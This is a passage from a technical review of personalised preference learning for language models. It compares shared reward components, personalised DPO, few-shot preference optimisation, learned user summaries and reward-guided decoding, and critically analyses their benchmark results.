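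In experiments by Barreto and colleagues, accuracy for new users rose as the number of simulated training users went from 20 to 100. This supports the value of more people, but it doesn't test the trade-off between more people and more labels per person. The number of labels per person stayed roughly constant, so the total number of labels rose as well.

### Using the population when a user's labels are few

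A new user's weights can predict their preferences less accurately than the pooled reward does if they are based on too few labels. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, five labels gave an accuracy of 59%, compared with 63% for the pooled reward. PReF's penalty doesn't fully solve this problem, because it pulls the weights towards zero. A user with no labels would have weights of zero, so every response would get the same score. It would be better to fall back on what most people like.

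*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds each user's reward from shared components for image generation. It writes each user's weights as G + bᵤ, where G is the same for everybody and bᵤ is the user's own deviation from it. The method penalises only bᵤ, so a user with no labels gets the weights G, and their weights move away from G as their labels accumulate.

They tested the method on 631 real people who had chosen between pairs of generated images. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, it predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.3% when everybody had the same weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that shared components can capture real individuals' tastes, although it concerns images rather than text. Splitting the weights into a shared part and each user's deviation from it accounted for only 0.7 points of the gain in this group, but it should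 matter more for people with fewer labels.

Lee and colleagues use a different method, variational reward factorisation, in which an encoder represents each user as a Gaussian, as in VPL. Each label provides an estimate of the user's tastes, and more certain estimates get more weight. Combining two equally uncertain estimates halves the variance. Each component also has a Gaussian in the same space, and the closer it is to the user's Gaussian, the more weight the component gets in that user's reward. The components' positions come from the whole population, so the encoder can place a new user relative to common tastes.

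Training also accounts for disagreement between components. Suppose a user has equal weights on two components, and one favours response A by 3 points while the other favours B by 1. The average gap is 1 point in favour of A, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry model would predict that the user picks A 73% of the time. Lee and colleagues divide the average gap by √(1 + π · variance / 8). The gaps here have a variance of 4, so the divisor is 1.6 and the prediction drops to 65%. If all the user's weight were on one component with a gap of 1, the variance would be zero and the prediction would stay at 73%.

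On real data from PRISM, removing this adjustment lowered accuracy for new users by 3.5 percentage points, to below the pooled reward's. The full method was only 1.4 points more accurate than the pooled reward, but its predicted probabilities were closer to how often users actually made each choice, with an average error of 2.7 percentage points against 8.4.

The results were much better on the most varied version of PersonalLLM, where each new user gave nine labels.

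| Method | Accuracy, training users | Accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF fitted its training users well but did worse than pooling for new users. Learning good components is not enough if nine labels can't determine a new user's weights. The comparison may somewhat understate PReF's performance, because the pairs new users labelled were chosen at random. PReF normally selects informative pairs, which helps it keep the number of labels low.

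### Turning shared rewards into responses

Shared components can also reduce the cost of reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues point out that a developer can train one policy for each component and combine them for any user, rather than training a policy per user. This follows from the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the divergence penalty. If πⱼ is the best policy for component j alone, the best policy for a user with weights θⱼ is proportional to

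π₀(y | x) · Πⱼ [πⱼ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]^θⱼ

where Πⱼ means multiplying over all the components. Six training runs could therefore serve any number of users. The formula applies to complete responses, so a system that combines the policies word by word only approximates it.

None of these studies tested this approach with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Barreto and colleagues used their reward to pick the best of up to 40 existing responses, and the simulated users preferred these to the responses picked using the pooled reward. Lee and colleagues picked from eight. Bai and colleagues kept their image generator fixed and adjusted the random noise it starts from, achieving a 63% win rate over the unpersonalised generator. The evidence for shared components therefore mainly concerns predicting choices and selecting responses.

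### The need for overlapping labels

PReF's savings depend on an unusual kind of population data, in which several people label the same pairs. Singular value decomposition finds components by comparing users' choices within each column of the table. If only one person has labelled each pair, every column has a single entry and there is nothing to compare. A person may have chosen a short response because they like brevity, or because it was better and everyone would have chosen it. Shenfeld and colleagues call learning components from such data "ill-posed", meaning that the data don't determine a single answer.

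PRISM has this problem because its participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated the missing labels by giving GPT-4o the profiles of PRISM participants, which include their stated values and demographic details, and asking it to choose as each person would. It did this for 50 participants on each of 2,262 prompts about controversial subjects, which produced the roughly 110,000 labels. These cover only about 3% of the possible combinations of participant and response pair. A smaller language model also wrote one response in each pair by revising an original response to suit a randomly chosen participant.

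PReF's results on PRISM therefore measure how well it predicts the choices GPT-4o made when simulating the participants. In one test, a language model acting as judge preferred PReF's responses to unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time after ten labels per user. It preferred responses that followed the participants' own written instructions 61.9% of the time. An earlier study found that simulated choices of this kind agree well with people's real ones, but a language model working from a short profile may be more consistent than a person and may rely on fewer aspects of a response. Either would make the choices easier to explain with six components.

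Bai and colleagues also relied on machine labels for the shared part of their system. A vision-language model checked 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style and mood, and the researchers compressed these attributes into 50 components. They then used people's choices to help train the components and to determine each user's weights. Machine labels take computation instead of people's time, but they can miss whatever the model doesn't detect.

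PReF's training procedure requires different people to label the same pairs, but methods that use shared components don't all need this overlap. Barreto and colleagues and Bose and colleagues need several labels from each person, but the pairs can all be different. Their components are functions of the text, so a model can connect one user's choice between two recipes with another's choice between two travel plans if both pairs contrast a long response with a short one. This works only if the underlying language model already represents the relevant differences well. Overlap shows directly where people disagree, but the same number of labels covers fewer responses. At 50 people per pair, 110,000 labels cover about 2,200 pairs.

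Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, have since released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For more than 2,500 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. A developer could use these overlapping labels to test whether PReF's components still work when the population labels come from people.

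Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that if the responses in a pair hardly differ in some respect, no number of labels will reveal who cares about it, even with overlap. The 15,000 people they surveyed disagreed widely over whether responses should reflect traditional or secular values, and whether they should emphasise security or self-expression. The 21 language models they tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included a traditional one. Standard training methods failed to learn these preferences from PRISM's responses, even though those came from 21 models. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%. Using more varied responses can make each population label more informative.

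## Training the policy directly on each user's preferences

Most work on personal rewards checks that the reward predicts users' choices but doesn't test how well a language model learns from it. Direct methods skip the separate reward and fit the policy itself to users' preference labels. They can use the same labels as a reward model, so any saving in data has to come from how they share information between users.

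### How the reward model drops out

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective as the two-stage method. Written out in full, the policy that maximises it is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model. PPO gets around the problem by sampling responses, and DPO gets around it with algebra. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

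r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward. The more the policy raises a response's probability above the reference policy's, the higher that implied reward. The term β · log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

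L(π) = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β · log[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)])

Training minimises the average of this loss over the labels. It needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the two responses, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The chosen response is now about 7 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin between their implied rewards is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which gives a predicted probability of 62% that the user will pick the chosen response, up from 50% before training. A prediction of 88% needs a margin of 2, or a gap of 20 between the two changes in log-probability.

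DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected response's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the chosen response less likely. When that happens, some of the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

DPO also has no natural stopping point for a user who always makes the same kind of choice, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two changes in log-probability grows, whatever the value of β. A variant called IPO fixes this by minimising (gap − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so IPO would leave the pair in the example as it is, while DPO would keep pushing the two responses apart.

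DPO can be personalised by making both the reward and the policy depend on the user u. The normalising term then becomes β · log Z(x, u), which still cancels because each label compares two responses for the same user. A developer can therefore keep the same loss and give the policy information about the user. The difficulty is choosing what information to give and how to obtain it from a few labels.

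### Direct methods for robots

DPO treats a complete response as a single action, but a robot takes many actions in a row, and people usually compare short recordings of its movements. Joey Hejna and colleagues developed two direct methods for this setting in 2023.

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that people prefer the recording whose actions are closer to the best ones available. The advantage of an action measures how good it is compared with what the best policy would achieve on average from the same position. When the objective also rewards some randomness, with a weight α, the best policy satisfies

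advantage = α · log π(action | position)

CPL puts this into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward. It adds up the log-probabilities of the actions in each recording, usually counting later actions slightly less. It then trains the policy to give the preferred recording the higher total, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. If the totals are −4 and −9 and α is 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the predicted preference is again 62%.

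Inverse preference learning (IPL) removes less, dropping the separate reward model but keeping much of reinforcement learning. It learns a function Q, which estimates the total future reward after taking an action in a given position. Q implies a reward for each step, equal to Q for the current action minus the discounted value of the next position. IPL trains Q so that these implied rewards match people's choices, then derives the policy from Q.

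Neither method distinguishes between users by itself, so a personalised version, as with DPO, has to give the policy or Q some description of the user.

### A learned embedding for each user

Personalised DPO, from Li and colleagues, represents each user with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. The embedding has the same form as the numbers that represent words inside the language model, and the method places it before the prompt, so the policy processes it like a few extra words. If the user has supplied text about themselves, such as their age or stated preferences, the policy receives that too.

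In the individual version, user i's embedding is e₀ + oᵢ, where e₀ is the same for everybody and oᵢ is the user's own offset. In the clustered version, the embedding is a weighted average of K shared embeddings, and only the K weights are specific to the user. The clustered version resembles the shared reward components of PReF and LoRe, except that the weights combine inputs to the policy instead of scores. It also has far fewer numbers to learn. In the summarisation experiment below, each user has five weights in the clustered version and an offset of about 41,000 numbers in the individual version.

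The loss has two parts:

α · L(π with the user's own embedding) + (1 − α) · L(π with the generic embedding e₀)

Both parts use the same labels. The first trains the policy to follow the individual user's preferences, and the second trains it to behave like an ordinary pooled model when the user is unknown. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiments.

For a user who wasn't in the training data, personalised DPO uses the generic embedding and any text the user has provided. New users don't have to provide labels, but the method also has no step for turning their labels into an embedding. A developer could learn one by training on those labels with the rest of the model fixed, but the experiments don't test this.

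### Tests with simulated preferences

For the ten TL;DR workers with simulated length preferences, individual embeddings raised accuracy from 75% with pooled DPO to 89% for workers in the majority, and from 25% to 94% for those in the minority. For workers not seen in training, accuracy was 55% with both methods, as expected from the design.

The policy also produced empty summaries for the three workers whose simulated preference was always for the shorter summary, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues regard this as the ideal result, since an empty response is the shortest possible. It does show that the policy had identified the rule, but a real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary. The result illustrates how far DPO can move beyond the compared responses when a user's choices are perfectly consistent, so over-optimisation remains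 a danger even without a reward model.

Shrinking each embedding to the size of a single word lowered accuracy for the ten workers by only 2 percentage points. Removing the generic part of the loss raised their accuracy from 91% to 94%, but accuracy for new users then fluctuated widely during training. The method did as well with five clusters as with individual embeddings, but with two clusters it scored only 51% for the minority. Two clusters should be enough for a population with two tastes, so the poor result is probably due to a difficulty in training. PReF had a similar problem when it learned components and weights together.

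A second test used P-SOUPS, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose between responses according to six written preferences in three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. Each preference counted as one user, with roughly 8,000 training labels. GPT-4 then judged the responses to 50 new instructions. On average, personalised DPO won 91% of comparisons with pooled DPO. This is unsurprising because each user's preference is the opposite of another's.

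Personalised DPO also won 70% of comparisons against the starting model when the prompt stated the user's preference, even though personalised DPO had to infer that preference from labels. For the user who wanted detailed answers, it won only 48%. The results suggest that training can convey a preference more effectively than an instruction, at least to Tulu, the 7-billion-parameter model in the experiment. But newer models follow instructions better, and no real user will give 8,000 labels.

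### The PRISM test

PRISM provides a more realistic test. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 6,431 of its comparisons. Pooled DPO received the same text about each participant, so any advantage of personalised DPO should come from the embeddings. GPT-4o was the judge and played the role of each participant, using their profile, feedback and other choices.

| Method | Win rate against pooled DPO | Win rate against the response the participant chose |
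|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | – | 42.1% |
| Individual embeddings | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| 10 clusters | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| 100 clusters | 65.8% | 60.5% |

These figures come from 76 samples from 20 participants. Even if the samples were independent, a win rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The 100-cluster version beat pooled DPO on three more samples than the 10-cluster version did, so the table can't show which design is best.

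Ties make the win rates harder to interpret because they count as wins for both sides. If two equally good systems tied on 20% of samples and split the rest evenly, each would have a win rate of 60%. A win rate slightly above 60% is therefore weaker evidence of a better system than it appears to be.

Ten of the 20 participants were also unseen in training, so personalised DPO had no more information about them than pooled DPO did. If it still did better for them, information about their individual preferences can't be the reason. The table combines their results with those of the ten participants whose embeddings the method had learned.

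A larger test covered 256 conversation turns from 70 participants. A 10-cluster version that received no text about the participants had a win rate of 65.4% against pooled DPO. The same version scored only 51.3% on the original 20 participants, which suggests the smaller sample is unreliable. The larger test is better evidence that embeddings learned from a few labels per person can help, although it still depends on GPT-4o's inferences about each participant.

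Li and colleagues also point out that the same embeddings and two-part loss could train a reward model for each user. The two-stage method could therefore use much of what makes their method efficient, such as the clusters and the generic embedding.

### Adapting to labels in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) gives the direct approach a way to handle new users. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, train the policy to read a user's labelled pairs in its prompt and respond accordingly. Each training step goes as follows:

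1. Pick a training user and draw a few of that user's labelled pairs, usually eight.
2. Put these pairs in the prompt, followed by a new question.
3. Apply the DPO or IPO loss to another pair that the same user has labelled for that question.

The policy learns from many users how choices on some questions predict choices on others. A new user labels eight pairs, which go into the prompt, and the weights stay fixed. The policy infers the user's preferences from these pairs, as VPL's encoder does, but it has no separate hidden variable and so no prior that could cause collapse.

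In another version, the policy first writes a description of the user from the labelled pairs, then responds with that description in its context. Singh and colleagues train the first step on pairs of descriptions, in which the preferred one is closer to the user's true description. They can do this because their training users are simulated and come with descriptions.

The main test, Roleplay, has 1,500 simulated users who differ in age, gender and location and ask everyday questions, such as what to do at the weekend. The evaluation used users and questions that were not in the training data. GPT-4o was given each user's description and compared each method's responses with those of an unadapted 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

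| Method | What it has about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled IPO | nothing | 72.4% |
| Unadapted model with labels in the prompt | labels | 63.2% |
| Supervised training on chosen responses, labels in the prompt | labels | 62.8% |
| VPL | labels | 67.3% |
| FSPO with the DPO loss | labels | 81.3% |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | labels | 82.6% |
| FSPO with inferred descriptions | labels | 90.3% |
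| Unadapted model with the true description | full description | 90.9% |

Pooled IPO beat the unadapted model 72% of the time without any information about the user, so much of FSPO's lead over that model comes from ordinary preference training. Personalisation accounts for about 10 points of the lead. Inferred descriptions add nearly 8 more without requiring more labels from the user.

VPL again did worse than a pooled method, as it had on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but Singh and colleagues don't explain how they ran it. VPL's original language experiments had no policy stage, so the 67.3% could depend as much on how the responses were produced as on VPL's reward. The result therefore can't establish that direct training is better than reward inference. A fairer test would train a reward model that takes the same eight labels as input, optimise a policy against it, and compare that policy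 with FSPO's.

The way the data were made also favours the result with inferred descriptions. GPT-4o consulted the users' descriptions both when choosing the preferred responses and when judging, so a policy that recovers a user's description has nearly all the information that determines its score. The inferred descriptions were still far from complete. In one published example, the user was a 53-year-old travel blogger from North America who loved spontaneous adventures. The policy's description mentioned storytelling, nature and human connection, but not the user's age, home or occupation.

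### Making simulated users useful

FSPO depends on simulated users who differ from one another but are each consistent in their choices. This is because the policy can't learn about individuals if all users agree, and the labels in the prompt can't help predict a user's next choice if that user's choices contradict one another.

To get varied responses, Singh and colleagues asked a model for several viewpoints on each question and then for a response from each viewpoint. For a question about learning to cook, one response might recommend videos and another a class. They also used several language models. The average similarity between responses fell from 0.94 for a single model to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means that two responses have the same meaning.

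Consistency was harder, because short descriptions leave many choices undetermined. A description that doesn't mention diet could lead GPT-4o to prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. When the description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a sentence to the description to justify it. Later choices had to agree with that sentence. Before this process, GPT-4o's choices were about as predictable as if it picked the same response two-thirds of the time, compared with 97% of the time afterwards.

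One objection is that simulated people have stereotyped tastes, since a language model invented them from an age, a gender and a place. Singh and colleagues reply that the random choices give users preferences the model wouldn't have guessed. That reduces stereotyping, but FSPO works by learning which tastes go together, and tastes assigned at random don't go together the way real people's do. Real users are also much less than 97% consistent.

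### A study with 50 people

Singh and colleagues tested the Roleplay model on 50 people recruited online, with equal numbers from each gender and continent. Participants labelled nine pairs, then chose between a personalised response and one from another model for each of 11 questions. They preferred the personalised FSPO response 68.2% of the time against the unadapted model, and 72.3% of the time against a model with supervised training on the same varied responses.

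To keep the comparison even, the researchers used responses of similar length, with no special formatting and the same number of viewpoints. If each participant made 11 comparisons with the unadapted model, the 95% interval would be about 64% to 72%, or somewhat wider because one person's answers tend to be similar. The result is good evidence that a policy trained entirely on simulated users can please real ones.

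The study with real people is weaker evidence for personalisation because it left out the pooled IPO model, which beat the unadapted model 72% of the time with simulated users and might have done nearly as well as FSPO there. The study of PReF had the same weakness. The questions were also mostly requests for recommendations, because the researchers deliberately avoided political and moral topics.

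Singh and colleagues ran FSPO on PRISM, which contains many such topics, and measured how often its implied reward ranked a held-out participant's choices correctly. It scored 82.8%, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. This 21-point gain is far larger than other methods have achieved on PRISM, including LoRe's disputed 10 points, but studies prepare PRISM's pairs differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If another group reproduced the gain with the same pairs for both methods, it would be the best evidence so far that direct training can personalise from real people's labels.

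### Where FSPO's data cost goes

A new user can provide eight labels in about four minutes, at half a minute each. Singh and colleagues contrast this with methods that explicitly model the distribution of users' rewards, which they describe as sample-inefficient. But FSPO needs few labels from a new user because it has already learned from a very large number of labels from the wider population. Its dataset contains 1.378 million synthetic examples across all tasks, including test examples. The training and development data for Roleplay alone contain 362,000, or at least 240 for each simulated user.

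Collecting that many labels from people would take about 3,000 hours. PReF used about 110,000 simulated labels for PRISM, and the four-type version of UltraFeedback-P has about 30,000. These studies had different aims, so the numbers can't be used to rank the methods, but they don't support the idea that FSPO needs less population data.

FSPO also did much worse with less data. Its win rate on Roleplay fell from 82.6% to 78.3% with half of the preference data for each user, and to 69.5% with a quarter. The last figure is below the 72.4% that pooled IPO achieved with the full dataset, though pooled IPO would probably have done worse with less data too.

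FSPO saves human effort because language models wrote the questions, the responses and the labels. One training run took about eight hours on eight graphics processors. The developer pays for this computation and accepts the risk that simulated tastes differ from real ones. Singh and colleagues suggest using such data to launch a service that has no labels yet, then training on real users' labels as they arrive. This approach is not specific to direct methods, so a developer could also train VPL on FSPO's dataset.

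### Direct training without preference labels

Many services have plenty of text that a user has written but no record of the user choosing between responses. Developers can still apply DPO by treating the user's own text as the chosen response and a machine-written alternative as the rejected one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that training on such pairs often makes a model worse.

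The experiments used 50 users who had long histories on each of four writing tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model's prompt included relevant examples of the user's earlier writing. The model was first trained to reproduce users' texts with ordinary supervised training, then trained with DPO, using a randomly sampled response as the rejected one. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with what the user wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1.

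| Task | Supervised, one model | Supervised, plus training for each user | DPO, random rejected responses | Gradient-aligned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.460 | 0.327 | 0.499 |
| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.164 | 0.264 |
| Amazon book reviews | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.332 | 0.386 |

On three of the tasks, DPO undid some of the gains from supervised training. On book reviews, it did better than the single supervised model but slightly worse than the one with extra training for each user.

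A likely reason is that random rejected responses are too easy to tell apart from human writing. The policy can widen the margin by moving away from typical machine-written text, without learning anything about the user. The user's own text can even become less probable, since DPO depends only on the margin. In an additional experiment on book reviews, Jin and colleagues used other people's reviews as the rejected responses, and DPO's score rose from 0.332 to 0.360. This fits the explanation, because two human reviews differ in individual style and opinion, which the policy is supposed to learn.

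Their remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. For each prompt, the supervised model writes ten candidates, and each candidate gets a score q for its overlap with the user's real text. The method then selects the pair with the highest value of

(1 − p) · (q₁ − q₂)

where p is the probability with which the model already prefers the first candidate to the second. Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.2 and p is 50%, while another has a gap of 0.3 and p is 88%. Their values are 0.10 and 0.036, so the method picks the first pair, from which the model still has more to learn.

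The formula comes from finding the DPO update that would most increase the average score. An update on a pair of responses moves the model's weights in the direction β(1 − p)(g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the directions that make the first and second response more probable. The direction that raises the average score is roughly q₁g₁ + q₂g₂. If g₁ and g₂ are at right angles and equally long, the dot product of the update and this direction is proportional to (1 − p)(q₁ − q₂). These conditions hold only approximately for two responses to the same prompt, but Jin and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds when the correlation between g₁ and g₂ is limited.

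Most of the benefit comes from the score rather than the factor (1 − p). Choosing the pair with the largest score gap, without that factor, gave 0.448 for abstracts and 0.496 for product reviews, almost the same as the full method. The evaluation also favours the method, which selects training pairs by ROUGE and is then judged on ROUGE. On METEOR, a different measure of similarity to the user's text, plain DPO scored highest of all the methods for book reviews.

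The remedy also brings back something very like a reward, because the score q rates each response for a particular user, as a personal reward model would. However, q comes from a fixed formula and needs no labels. It works only where the user has already written a text to compare with, which rules out most questions that people ask an assistant. The finding shows that direct training depends heavily on which pairs it gets, and that someone without labels needs another way to judge what the user would like. It doesn't count against personalised DPO or FSPO when the labels record actual choices.

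Jin and colleagues also tried training a separate set of additional weights for each user on the selected pairs. On abstracts, this scored 0.391, compared with 0.448 when all 50 users shared one model and their histories appeared in the prompt. The pattern was the same for product reviews and headlines. Jin and colleagues suggest that one user's data are too scarce and noisy to train on separately, even when that user has an unusually long history.

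## Using the user's history at run time

Jin and colleagues gave their shared model each user's history in its prompt, but they had also trained it on the users' texts. Run-time methods skip that training. They keep the weights of the model that writes the responses fixed and supply everything specific to the user through past examples, a written summary or scores from a reward model.

The main argument for run-time methods is that they take less work and computation than training for each user. According to Rezk and colleagues, a developer who used reinforcement learning for each user would have to manage a set of extra weights for each one, keep an unstable form of training under control every time, and use orders of magnitude more computation than run-time adaptation needs. With run-time methods, a new example can also take effect on the next request, the user can delete an example without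 any retraining, and the developer can personalise a model whose weights they can't change, such as GPT-4o.

The argument about overhead applies only to methods that train a separate policy for each user. VPL and FSPO train one shared policy, so they avoid most of this overhead too. Run-time methods also have their own overhead, because the model has to process the user's information on every request. Eight past documents of 300 words each add 2,400 words to the prompt.

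### Retrieving past examples

Retrieval ranks the user's past texts by how well they match the new request and puts the best few in the prompt. *CARD* (2026) uses BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. When the task is to write a scientific abstract, it includes up to four of the user's earlier papers. Retrieval doesn't require preference labels, but the user must have written something similar before.

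*LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark for longer texts such as abstracts and product reviews, reports that retrieval raised word overlap with the user's real text (ROUGE-1) by an average of 30%. However, some of that gain may not come from personalisation, because an old product review also shows the model what a product review looks like, and somebody else's review might do that equally well.

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by replacing one of the user's records with similar records from other people. If the user's own record raises the average log-probability of each word in the user's real text by 0.10, and the substitutes raise it by 0.07, only 0.03 of the gain is specific to the user.

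They use this measure to train a small controller called ENOUGH, which adds records to the prompt one at a time and decides when to stop. It may add none, because some requests don't depend on the user, and extra records can repeat or contradict earlier ones. To train it, they try many combinations of records and score each by total gain, personal gain and the length it adds to the prompt. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, ENOUGH beat eight other ways of choosing records on all six tasks, though often narrowly. On writing titles for scientific papers, it scored 48.2 on ROUGE-1 (on a scale from 0 to 100), compared with 47.5 for the best alternative and 45.5 for BM25.

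### Writing a summary of the user

A summary takes up less of the prompt than the records it is based on, and the user can read and correct it. Any language model can write one, but it may pick out the wrong things. In the Pets data, where users differ in whether they prefer cats or dogs, a model that had not been trained to write these summaries described one user as preferring short, factual information.

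Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train the summariser to avoid this in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Their method, PLUS, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, alternates between training the summariser and training a reward model. The summariser reads a few of a user's past conversations and writes a summary, usually of under 50 words. The reward model reads that summary with a new prompt and two responses, and predicts which response the user chose. PPO trains the summariser, giving it a higher reward when its summary leads the reward model to assign a higher probability to the user's actual choice. The reward model then trains on the new summaries. PLUS therefore keeps both reward inference and reinforcement learning, but uses the latter to train the summariser instead of the model that answers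 the user. The earlier *RLPF* (2024) also rewards summaries that help a model predict what a user does next, but keeps that model fixed.

The table shows the accuracy of a reward model with half a billion parameters on UltraFeedback-P, depending on what it knows about the user.

| Information about the user | Two user types | Four user types |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled reward) | 58.1% | 53.5% |
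| VPL's hidden variable | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Past examples in full | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The user's true preferences | 69.1% | 70.6% |

The PLUS summary was as useful as knowing the user's true preferences when there were two types of user, but much less useful than that when there were four. With two types, training the summariser also mattered more than using a powerful one. A 3-billion-parameter reward model scored 59.3% with summaries from GPT-4o and 69.9% when trained alongside a small summariser. With four types, the difference was less than 2 points.

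PLUS also handled new subjects well. After training on users who preferred cats or dogs, it predicted choices between birds and rabbits with 94% accuracy. A reward model given the past examples in full scored 73%, and VPL scored 45%.

New users may not have to label anything. On the two-type data, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.3% when the summariser saw the responses a user had chosen but not the ones they had rejected. But the user had preferred each of these responses to another, so it carried information about their taste. An ordinary conversation contains whatever the assistant wrote, whether or not the user liked it, so it probably reveals less. PLUS also needs population labels, about 10,000 for the two-type data and 40,000 for the four-type data.

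The results on PRISM are much weaker. In new conversations with people from the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices correctly and the pooled reward 59.8%. For 308 unseen people, the pooled reward did better, at 62.9% against 59.7% for PLUS. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being small for how varied its users are.

They nevertheless report that GPT-4o with PLUS summaries beat GPT-4o without them in 72% of comparisons for these unseen people. The judge was a reward model that was given each person's survey answers about what they value in a response. It predicted the same people's real choices with only 62.3% accuracy, slightly below the pooled reward's, so the win rate is weak evidence that they would prefer the personalised responses. In a more direct test, GPT models predicted the people's choices. The summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy for unseen people from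 65.9% to 72.1%, but the newer GPT-4.1 scored about 74% with or without them.

In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) aim to produce summaries that a user could carry from one service to another. Their 8-billion-parameter model, AlignXplore+, updates an existing summary as new interactions arrive, without rereading the old ones. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a summary is the probability that another language model assigns to the user's real choice after reading it. The reward for an early summary also includes part of the average reward of the later summaries built on it, which favours summaries that are easy to update.

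AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1% across nine benchmarks. Its base model averaged 72.1% when it wrote summaries without the extra training, and 59.0% when it used the raw history. However, summaries can lose useful detail. In predicting which of two films a person would prefer, the raw history gave 88.6% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AlignXplore+ summary.

Summaries of people's preferences transferred from conversations to news, but not from news to conversations. Summaries based on conversations predicted people's choices of news articles with 74.9% accuracy, while those based on news clicks predicted preferences in conversations with 51.1% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Liu, Guan and colleagues built these tests by combining existing datasets, so the tests only approximate one person using two services.

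Removing rejected items from users' histories barely changed AlignXplore+'s accuracy on recommendations, which went from 78.9% to 78.6%. Its accuracy at choosing between responses fell from 75.0% to 63.8% on the dataset it had trained on. PLUS lost far less in a similar test, possibly because its training included histories without rejected items. A system that learns from full comparisons may therefore do much worse when users supply only things they liked.

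*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trials of text summaries on LinkedIn's systems. Adding the summaries to the search stage raised Recall@10, the share of relevant items that appear in the top ten results, by 3%. In replays of past logs, the summaries also increased predicted clicks, even for users who had never stated any preferences.

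### Reward-guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding keeps reward inference and drops reinforcement learning. At each step, the fixed model proposes its most probable next words. Each candidate word v gets the score

log π₀(v | prompt and text so far) + λ · r(text so far, with v added)

and the system picks the word with the highest score. The number λ sets how strongly the reward influences the choice. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, so that their log-probabilities differ by 0.69. If the reward for the second word is 1 point higher, the system picks it at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.5.

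The score closely resembles the formula for the policy that reinforcement learning aims for, with λ in place of 1/β. In that formula, the log-probability of a complete response is log π₀ + r/β plus a constant. But the reward model is usually trained on complete responses, and decoding requires it to score unfinished ones. For a user who likes short answers, the first ten words of a long answer may look just like those of a short one.

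The run-time methods differ in how much they depend on preference labels.

| Method | Population labels | Labels from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples | not needed | not needed |
| Summary from an untrained model | not needed | not needed |
| PLUS | needed | replaceable by past conversations |
| AlignXplore+ | needed, but clicks and purchases can supply them | helpful, especially for choosing between responses |
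| Reward-guided decoding with PReF, LoRe or VPL | needed | needed |

### Does a more accurate reward guide a model better?

Rezk and colleagues tested whether reward accuracy predicts how well a personal reward works in decoding. They used TL;DR with two styles of preference, the real choices in PRISM, and a new dataset called Pref-LaMP. The personal rewards came from PReF, VPL, two versions of LoRe, two simple baselines with a small separate network for each user, and PAL, which places users among shared prototypes. They compared these with three pooled rewards, personalised DPO and in-context learning.

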